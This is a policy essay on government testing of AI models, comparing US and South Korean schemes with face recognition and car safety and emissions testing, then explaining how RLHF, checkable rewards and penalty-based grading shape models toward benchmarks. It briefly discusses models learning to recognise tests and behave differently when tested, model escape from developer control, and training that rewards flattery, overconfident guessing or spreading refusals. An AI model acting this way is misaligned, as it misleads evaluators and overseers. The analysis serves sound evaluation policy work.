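A developer that wants to avoid such treatment needs to know what the government requires. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody knew what safety standards would satisfy the administration, and that even the administration did not seem to know. Axios described a system of company-by-company interventions with few published standards. A developer in this position can lobby officials or delay its launch, but it has no definite standard to train towards. China publishes the pass rates for its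 release test, so developers there at least know the target.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea has connected scores to training more directly. In August 2025, its Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build national foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt. The teams were LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage. The ministry offered support, including computing power and data, and planned to drop teams after successive rounds of evaluation. A team that did badly would lose some of the resources it needed to train its next model.

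In the first round, which ended in January 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judgement for 35 and user assessments for 25. LG AI Research came first in all three parts. The ministry dropped NC AI for its low total. It also dropped Naver Cloud, which had scored well enough to continue, for using a vision encoder with trained weights from Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder turns images into a form that a language model can process. The ministry decided that using this one broke the requirement to develop the model independently.

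Critics replied that developers everywhere reuse open components and that the ministry had not defined independence precisely enough at the start. Earlier that month, the head of another Korean AI company had similarly accused Upstage of deriving its model from a Chinese one. Upstage opened its training records to inspection, and the accuser apologised. After the round, the ministry offered the vacant place to new applicants. Naver Cloud and NC AI chose not to apply, and Motif Technologies won the place.

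The contest gives developers strong reasons to do well on the tests, but the Naver decision shows that a rule about how a company builds its model can matter more than the model's test score. Such a rule can also lead to a worse model. If a team could get a better model by adapting an existing encoder than by training its own from scratch, it would still have to train its own to stay in the contest. The scores' effect on model quality is harder to judge, because all five teams already had commercial reasons to build good models and the ministry had no comparable group that trained without the contest.

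### Whether testing should be compulsory

Three proposals in the United States would replace parts of the voluntary system with legal duties, but they differ in the consequences a test result could have.

The American AI Security Act would give the government the most direct control. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

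The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but could deploy it anyway if the government missed its deadline. A recommendation can influence training more precisely than a score can, because the agency could tell a developer to remove a particular ability or strengthen a safeguard, and then check whether it had done so. The bill would also make the result depend heavily on the agency's judgement, and an agency without enough testers would have to choose between hurried reviews and missed deadlines.

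The FRONTIER Act concentrates on disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the original version, which covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would have stopped states from adding new substantive duties in those areas, so the federal rules would have been the most that any state could demand of developers there. In November, Trahan issued an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

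Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that the framework behind it covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would review the developers regularly and have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill.

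Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. A poor benchmark score alone would rarely be enough, because it does not show that such harm is likely soon. Anthropic has an interest in these limits because the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June.

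Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security reviews, and that private testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to conduct them. The Congressional Research Service identifies related weaknesses in the executive order: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. A company that refuses gets its model to customers up to 30 days earlier than one that cooperates. If enough customers care about speed, a voluntary system penalises the developers that take testing most seriously, whereas a compulsory one delays all covered developers equally.

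A public law can also limit what officials may do. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts when the government restricts a model. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully create a compulsory permit system unless an existing or new law authorised it. Legislation could therefore protect developers better than an officially voluntary programme that leaves them worrying about what will happen if they refuse.

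One argument for voluntary testing is that developers have already given CAISI unreleased models and versions with their safeguards removed, without any law requiring them to. The centre says it drafted the agreements so that it could respond quickly to technical progress. Congress might take years to amend a law that specified the wrong test. Developers may also speak more freely about a weakness when the testers cannot use it to stop a release. If testing were compulsory, a company's lawyers might advise it to provide only what the law requires.

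Test results can be more informative when less depends on them. A developer gains little by training a model for a voluntary, private diagnostic test that cannot affect its sales. If the same test decided whether the company could release a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the company would have more reason to train for it, and the government might learn less from the results.

Other objections concern power and competition. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, including restrictions on speech. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on release and export could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. A 30-day review is short compared with the time needed to build a model, but repeated delays could matter when companies release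 new versions every few months. The competition argument is weaker against a duty to report results after release, because that need not delay releases.

Voluntary testing works best when developers and officials want the same information. Officials cannot use it to compel access if a developer refuses to share a dangerous model, though after the events of June a company may doubt how free it is to refuse. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order's benchmark could eventually support a compulsory system. Companies that cooperate now may therefore be helping to build a test they will later have to take. A law could require access and honest reporting without setting a pass mark. This would close the largest gap in the voluntary system, and developers would have less reason to train for the test than if a licence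 depended on it, but officials would still need some power to act on what they found.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

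## What government tests did to cars and face recognition

Governments tested cars and face recognition software long before they tested generative AI models. Those tests show how manufacturers respond to official testing and how much their response affects users.

### Finding a face among millions

A developer sends NIST its face recognition software as a compiled program, and NIST runs it on its own computers. In the search version of the test, the software receives a photo of a person and must find another photo of that person in a large database. NIST (2018) withheld the photos from developers and published ranked tables that named each developer. The test has no pass mark, but vendors advertise their results. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a face recognition company based in France, announced that it had come first in most of the latest search scenarios.

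Face recognition software became much more accurate between 2013 and 2018. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, repeated a 2013 test exactly, searching among 1.6 million people. In 2013 the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches. By June 2018 the best algorithm failed in only 0.23%, and at least 28 developers had overtaken the 2013 leader. Because the test was the same, the gain cannot be due to easier questions.

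Most of that improvement cannot be credited to the test. NIST was already testing in 2010, and over the next three years the leading developer cut its misses by about 30% and other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. Misses fell steeply later, when companies replaced their old methods with convolutional neural networks, a kind of machine learning model that works well on images. NIST did not invent these networks, but it may have helped them spread, since its rankings showed each company how far it had fallen behind and developers received technical feedback between rounds. Grother and colleagues say that NIST's evaluations "have fostered improvements in the state of the art", but there is no similar industry without such a test to compare with.

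Developers responded more directly to face masks. During the pandemic, they began to train their software on partly covered faces, and average error rates in NIST's mask test fell by about a quarter, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*. Even here, customers wanted the same improvement that NIST was measuring.

These tests are difficult to game. Developers have not seen the photos, so they cannot memorise them, and each can submit a new entry to NIST only once every four months, which limits trial and error. The easiest way for a developer to mislead buyers would be to enter software that differs from what it sells, because NIST tests prototypes. Buyers can also expect too much from an honest score. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that 233 of 503 algorithms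 were more than 99% accurate with carefully posed photos, but none reached that level with unposed ones.

### What happened after the 2019 report

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photos and compared the errors by sex, age, and race or country of birth. They found the largest differences in false positives, in which the software matches photos of two different people. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rates of false negatives, in which the software fails to match two photos of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

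With good-quality photos from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. However, several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so large gaps were avoidable.

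The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, replied that the ratios made small numbers look large. It pointed out that nearly all the comparisons between countries outside Somalia gave false match rates below 1%. But 1% is high for some uses. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, cites Apple's claim of a false match rate of about one in a million for unlocking a phone.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now makes it easier for buyers to compare algorithms on this point by listing each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex. Gaps between groups remain. In Grother's slides from June 2026, one algorithm's threshold was meant to give about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. Among men aged 20 to 35, its rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 for one region of birth to about 1 in 1,550 for another.

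Better software also helps only after customers install it. UK police search a national database of custody photos with an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* of an evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, says this search function was last upgraded in 2021, more than a year after NIST's report on demographic differences. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that Cognitec had since updated its product several times and NIST had recorded improvements, but the police database still used the 2020 version.

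The laboratory found that this version had a false positive rate of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, as Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT. Ministers had known of a bias since October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully argued for keeping the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. NIST had given vendors a reason to improve, but these forces wanted more potential suspects, which NIST's ranking did not reward.

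The Home Office plans to move to a new service. According to its *Summary* (2025), the same laboratory has tested the Idemia algorithm intended for that service. A spokesperson said the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias", according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A small test can miss a real difference, so how reassuring this result is depends on the size of the test.

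### The side of the car that nobody tested

The US government has crashed new cars into barriers and published the results since the late 1970s. It now gives each model up to five stars, which buyers can see on the window sticker. A car with a low rating can still be sold, but the rating can reduce its sales. By the late 2000s most new cars earned four or five stars, so the government made its tests harder from the 2011 model year.

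A test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, provides better evidence of how manufacturers respond. In 2012 the institute introduced the small-overlap test, in which a car at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front. The crash resembles hitting a tree or pole with one corner of the car, and the barrier largely misses the structure that absorbs the force of a wider impact. The institute bases its safety awards partly on the ratings, and carmakers advertise the awards.

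At first only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating, and 40% were rated poor. Manufacturers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three quarters of which then earned a good rating. But the institute had tested only the driver's side. When it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, one performed at a good level, three were acceptable, two were marginal and one was poor.

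The 2015 Toyota RAV4 was the poor one. The crash pushed its structure in up to 13 inches further on the passenger's side than the equivalent crash did on the driver's side, and its door opened. For the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar holding its door hinges tore off. These two vehicles looked different on the left and right once engineers removed the outer parts. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides but also performed much worse on the passenger's side, so an inspector could not have found the problem by looking.

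This comparison isolates the test's effect unusually well. The same company builds both sides of a car in the same year, with the same technology available, so general progress in car design cannot explain a large difference between them. Small differences are weaker evidence, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals also strengthen the driver's side, and seven models are a small sample.

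The carmakers had not cheated. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles quickly. Their designs also depended on which tests other organisations ran. In a spot check with the older moderate-overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, two of the SUVs protected both sides about equally well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the opposite side, so a model sold worldwide had to pass on both, but no other organisation ran the small-overlap test.

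The institute then began rating the passenger's side as well. In the tests that The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) describes, no midsize car's structure was rated poor or marginal on that side. From the 2018 model year, a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's top award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. The institute could instead have picked the side at random. Mays notes in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* that it already did this when testing roof strength, which gave automakers a reason to reinforce both sides and added nothing to the cost of testing.

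The stronger structures appear to save lives in real crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, drivers of vehicles with a good driver-side rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11% for an acceptable rating and 5% for a marginal one, so moving from acceptable to good added little.

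The study covered all frontal crashes because federal records do not identify small-overlap crashes, where the benefit is probably larger. The researchers adjusted for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics. But a company that strengthened the front corner may have improved other parts of the car at the same time, and those changes may account for some of the 12%. By 2023 virtually every vehicle tested had a good rating on both sides, which is a success for safety but means the ratings do little to help buyers choose between cars.

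### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

European regulators used to measure a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory, where the driver followed a fixed 20-minute pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle. A model had to meet legal pollution limits before anyone could sell it. Its carbon dioxide figure affected the owner's tax in many countries and counted towards the manufacturer's target.

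Carmakers knew the test's driving pattern in advance, and its gentle acceleration put little load on the engine. The rules also allowed them to prepare the test car, for instance by fully charging its battery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that average carbon dioxide emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by less than 10% in 2001 but by about 40% in 2015.

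If the gap between laboratory and road emissions grows, a small improvement can look large in the official figures. Suppose the official figure falls from 170 to 120 grams per kilometre, a cut of 29%, while the gap grows from 10% to 40%. Emissions on the road then fall from 187 to 168 grams, a cut of 10%.

Volkswagen went further and broke the law. It installed software in its diesel cars that recognised a laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the controls on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, at full strength during the test and relaxed them on the road, where some American models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy when they drove cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. US regulators investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September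 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of the cost of buying back cars and compensating their owners.

In September 2017, the EU began to require road tests and a more demanding laboratory test for new models. Diesel cars could at first emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, and regulators later reduced this allowance. The road test sets no limit for carbon dioxide, and a smaller gap between road emissions and official figures remains. The European Commission found that petrol and diesel cars first registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in their official figures.

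### Which conditions hold for generative models

These tests measured things that stayed the same from year to year and did not depend on the tester's opinion. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, and an inch of intrusion into the cabin meant the same in 2023 as in 2012. Tests that check a generative model's calculations or run its code share this advantage, but tests of whether its advice is helpful or its refusals are justified do not.

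NIST protected its face recognition tests by using photos that developers had not seen, but the crash tests worked without secrecy. Carmakers knew the speed and the barrier, and the surest way to get a good rating was to build a car that protected the driver in that kind of crash. An AI developer that knows the questions can get a high score more easily by training its model on the answers, so generative models need secret tests more than cars do. NIST could keep its photos secret by running the software on its own machines, which testers often cannot do with a generative model.

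Secrecy would not have protected the passengers in the RAV4 either, because nobody tested their side. Testers can choose at random between a car's two front corners, but a language model has to deal with an enormous range of subjects, languages and kinds of user. Random selection can cover only those the testers have thought of.

Generative models are also harder to check in real use than cars. The insurers' researchers could identify each crashed vehicle's model from its identification number, look up its rating and count the deaths. Bad medical advice from a chatbot is not recorded in police reports, and few people know how often a chatbot gives good advice. Developers also change their products after release, while a car's structure stays the same. An agency that uses a model for one task could still keep its own records and check a random sample of the answers, much as the National Physical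 Laboratory tested the algorithm the police were using.

Penalties exist in some places, but the EU has no pass mark for AI models that it could enforce as it enforces an emissions limit. Deception would also be harder to prove than in Volkswagen's case, where investigators could establish that the software was designed to cheat. A generative model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, so a law against cheating would have to cover models that behave differently when tested, even if nobody planned it.

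## How human-feedback training moves a model towards a test

The developer of a language model can often raise its score just by changing which answers it rewards after pretraining, whereas a carmaker has to redesign part of the car to raise a crash rating. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to do this, and a fairly simple formula predicts how far a given reward will shift a model's behaviour.

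### Turning preferences into a reward

Researchers described the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where they used it to turn GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. It has four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the pretrained model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many requests, and people say which they prefer.
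3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences. It gives each answer a number.
4. The developer trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, then:

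chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Only the gap matters, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. The developer adjusts the reward model until it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

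The formula bases the size of a reward on the share of raters who agree. If 88 out of 100 raters prefer a polite refusal to an answer, the refusal earns about 2 more units than the answer, whether their preference is slight or strong. Raters' weaknesses also affect the reward. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that RLHF rewards confident answers whether or not they are right.

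### How far a reward moves a model

In the fourth step, the developer looks for the model with the highest value of:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one, taken over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. β sets how heavily training penalises each unit of distance, so a high β keeps the model close to its starting point.

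*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the exact solution. For each possible answer to a request:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model refuses a certain class of chemistry requests 10% of the time, and the reward model scores every refusal 2 units higher than every answer. If β is 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of refusals by exp(2 / 0.5), or about 54.6. Refusals then have a weight of 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46, while answers stay at 0.9. Refusals make up 5.46 / 6.36 of the total, so the best model under this objective refuses about 86% of the time. Refusing every time would raise the average reward by another 0.28 units, but it would raise the penalty by 0.36.

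The result depends heavily on how often the model refused to begin with. The table shows the best refusal rate when a refusal earns 2 extra units.

| Starting refusal rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 75% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0007% | 0.005% | 0.3% |

A reward may barely affect a behaviour that the model almost never shows, even if it would make a fairly common behaviour dominant. This is one reason to train the model on example answers first, which can make a rare behaviour common enough for rewards to reinforce.

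Developers often use a smaller β than this. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses 0.05, and 0.0325 with a larger reward model, because a better reward model is harder to overoptimise. With β at 0.05, a gap of 0.2 has the same effect as the gap of 2 in the example. But reward models score on different ranges, so β alone does not show how strongly a developer has pushed the model.

The formula also describes perfect optimisation, which real training only approaches. It treats each request separately, but a developer adjusts one set of parameters that the model uses for every request. Rewarding refusals of dangerous chemistry questions can therefore make the model refuse harmless ones more often.

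### Where a benchmark enters

None of these formulas contains a benchmark, but developers can bring one in at several points.

A developer that expects a government test on chemistry can add thousands of chemistry requests to its training prompts, so that the reward acts on the behaviour the test will measure. It can also change its instructions to raters. In the refusal example, suppose that raters were evenly split between preferring a refusal and preferring an answer, and that 88% preferred the refusal after the developer told them to favour it. The reward gap would rise from 0 to 2, and the best refusal rate from 10% to 86%, even with no test items in the training data.

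A developer can also turn the test's marking scheme into a reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes a template for doing this with a written rubric. A grading model receives one item from the rubric, some marked examples, the conversation and the new answer, and returns its reasoning and a whole-number score. A developer could put a published government rubric into the same template.

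Finally, developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choose one to release or train further. The InstructGPT researchers found that after one pass through the example answers, their models started to get worse at predicting answers they had not trained on, but further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. A developer who chose a checkpoint by how well it predicted those answers would therefore have kept an earlier one than a developer who chose by human preference. Either developer could only select a behaviour that some checkpoint already had.

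InstructGPT also shows how benchmark results can change the training method. RLHF had lowered the model's scores on public language tests, so the researchers mixed some of the original pretraining back in to reverse the drop. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that developers generally do in practice optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Most of the group came from OpenAI, so they had seen such decisions from the inside.

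Secrecy blocks some of these routes. A developer cannot use hidden items as a reward, and it cannot choose between many checkpoints if the tester limits submissions, as NIST does in its face recognition tests. But the developer can still write new prompts and change its instructions to raters.

### Answers that a program can check

For an arithmetic problem or code, a program can provide the reward directly by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the training objective, which has the same penalty for drift as RLHF but a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

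*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies noisy and conflicting human judgements as the main difficulty in RLHF, and a shortage of successes to reward as the main difficulty in training on checkable answers. The shortage matters because the usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), learns by comparing a group of the model's answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the answers with positive results more likely.

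If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so before the division each right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would produce a right answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

Developers like rewards that a program can check because these are cheap and consistent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, adds that they are hard to game, provided that the program checks for the actual goal. Flattery does not help bad code pass automated tests, but bad code can still pass if the tests are poor.

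Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models on open-ended requests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model judges an answer against several written criteria and combines the results into one reward. This allows training on tasks without a single right answer, but the training then depends on the quality of the judge.

In 2026, developers use all three kinds of reward. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls checkable rewards the dominant approach for models that reason at length. These rewards work best for mathematics and code. Human preferences remain necessary where quality is subjective or depends on context. Companies disclose little about how they balance the three in their best models.

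A government's choice of test affects how easily developers can train for it. They could immediately use an arithmetic test's marking program to reward a model's correct answers during training. For a test of advice on welfare benefits, they would need human raters or a model judge, whose scores may not match what the government wanted.

### What training changes easily

Human-feedback training easily changes a model's tone and format. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that starts too many answers with "Certainly". One test for the word can fix this, because dropping the word hardly affects other scores. The worked example suggests that refusals are also easy to change, and meeting China's required refusal rates mostly takes changes of this kind.

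Knowledge is harder to change. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why a pretrained model gives false answers about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if its training data contain no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get capital cities wrong, because they appear many times. A later reward can train the model to say that it does not know a birthday, but does not supply the date. Adding the missing facts in post-training is risky. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that training on new information at first reduced false statements and later increased them.

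A model can learn to judge its own answers in one subject and carry that habit over to another without gaining knowledge of the new subject. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems to state how likely its answer was to be right. Without further training, its stated confidence on factual questions was about as accurate as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much more capable models, though it got far fewer of the questions right.

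*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers often makes its confidence less accurate and increases its wrong answers in other subjects. A developer could therefore improve a model's mathematics score while making it worse at something the government did not test.

Human-feedback training can miss rare failures because it can't penalise a failure that never appears in the training answers. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, 100,000 training answers have only about a 10% chance of including an example. Developers can search for such failures deliberately, but only where they think to look.

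### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A state could influence training most usefully by changing how benchmarks treat uncertainty. Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading encourages this. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a model with even a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing.

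Of ten influential benchmarks reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score a fair answer containing a falsehood above an admission of uncertainty.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. If the model's chance of being right is c, an answer earns on average:

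c − 3 × (1 − c) = 4c − 3

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0, answering gains points on average only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. An answer with a 90% chance gains 0.6 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know", 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentive.

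Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first guesses on the other 40 and, on average, gets 72 right and 28 wrong in total. The second abstains on those 40. Ordinary grading gives the first model 72% and the second 60%. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the first scores 72 − 84 = −12 and the second scores 60.

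Real models show the same reversal. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. The safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer that cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt instead explained a scoring rule equivalent to deducting 1 point for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score.

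| Model | Accuracy, ordinary grading | Accuracy with safeguard | Score, stated penalty of 1 | Score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The experiment shows that the grading rule can change which version of a model looks better, but not that developers would change their training in response. Without the safeguard, all four models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough to avoid scoring below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them at those penalties.

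### Training a model to respond to the penalty

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers may achieve little by itself. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with penalties of up to 100 points. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, yet the models almost never abstained, even on very hard questions. When the researchers used each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer, every score on the hardest benchmark improved but stayed below zero, because the models were also overconfident.

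Developers can train for the rule directly, though the first attempt failed. Wu and colleagues put a random threshold in each training prompt and based the reward on the matching penalty. The model abstained more often, but about equally at every threshold, even when told to guess. They had more success rewarding accurate confidence. If the model states a confidence of p, it receives 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. Its average reward is highest when its stated confidence matches its actual chance of being right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it says 60% but only 0.2 if it says 100%. A separate rule can then withhold answers when the stated confidence is below the user's chosen threshold.

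He, He and colleagues (2026) found a technical reason for the earlier failure in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which can remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose six of eight answers are right and two are wrong. After the division, each right answer gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, whether an error costs 1 point or 9. The training prompts included different thresholds, but in most groups the rewards gave the model no reason to respond to them differently.

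He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest rewards to keep training stable. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased their model's abstention rate from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. One model can therefore learn to respond to different stakes, but this one's accuracy was still well below the 90% set in the prompt. It was also a small model answering questions with checkable answers, and nobody has shown the same result for a leading commercial model giving open-ended advice.

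### The case for a government test

A developer that trains its model to abstain when unsure will lose points on most well-known benchmarks to competitors whose models keep guessing. A government can change this incentive if it has something to offer, such as contracts. It could deduct points for wrong answers and favor bidders whose models abstain when they are likely to be wrong. It could add this penalty to an existing test without writing new questions. An agency also knows something about how much harm mistakes do in its own work, which can help it set the confidence threshold for answering. A 75% threshold might suit a tool that suggests search terms, while a tool that checks drug doses might need 95%, which means deducting 19 points for each wrong answer.

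But Kalai and colleagues doubt that another hallucination test would be enough while the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing, and they want those benchmarks to change. A government test would need consequences large enough to outweigh those of all the other benchmarks, or the other benchmarks would have to adopt its scoring rule, which their owners could do without any government.

Users also rarely state a threshold. A developer could train its model to be cautious when the prompt announces a penalty and to guess the rest of the time. The model would do well on the test, but most users would see no benefit. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses such a test on commercial products that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for an error, equivalent to an 80% threshold, but the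 prompt doesn't mention this. The test measures how the products behave as sold, but their makers may object that no one specified how cautious the products should be.

It is also unclear how much false confidence comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not separate the effects of the two by experiment. Where missing knowledge is the main cause, a penalty for wrong answers can only replace them with abstentions. That is an improvement for someone checking a drug dose, but may not be for someone who wants ideas and can easily discard the bad ones.

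Some argue that no scoring rule can eliminate hallucination. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, according to *The System Hallucination Scale*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both can be right, since a model that says "I don't know" fails to give the true answer without stating a falsehood. A government still has to decide how many useful answers it is willing to lose to avoid a wrong one.

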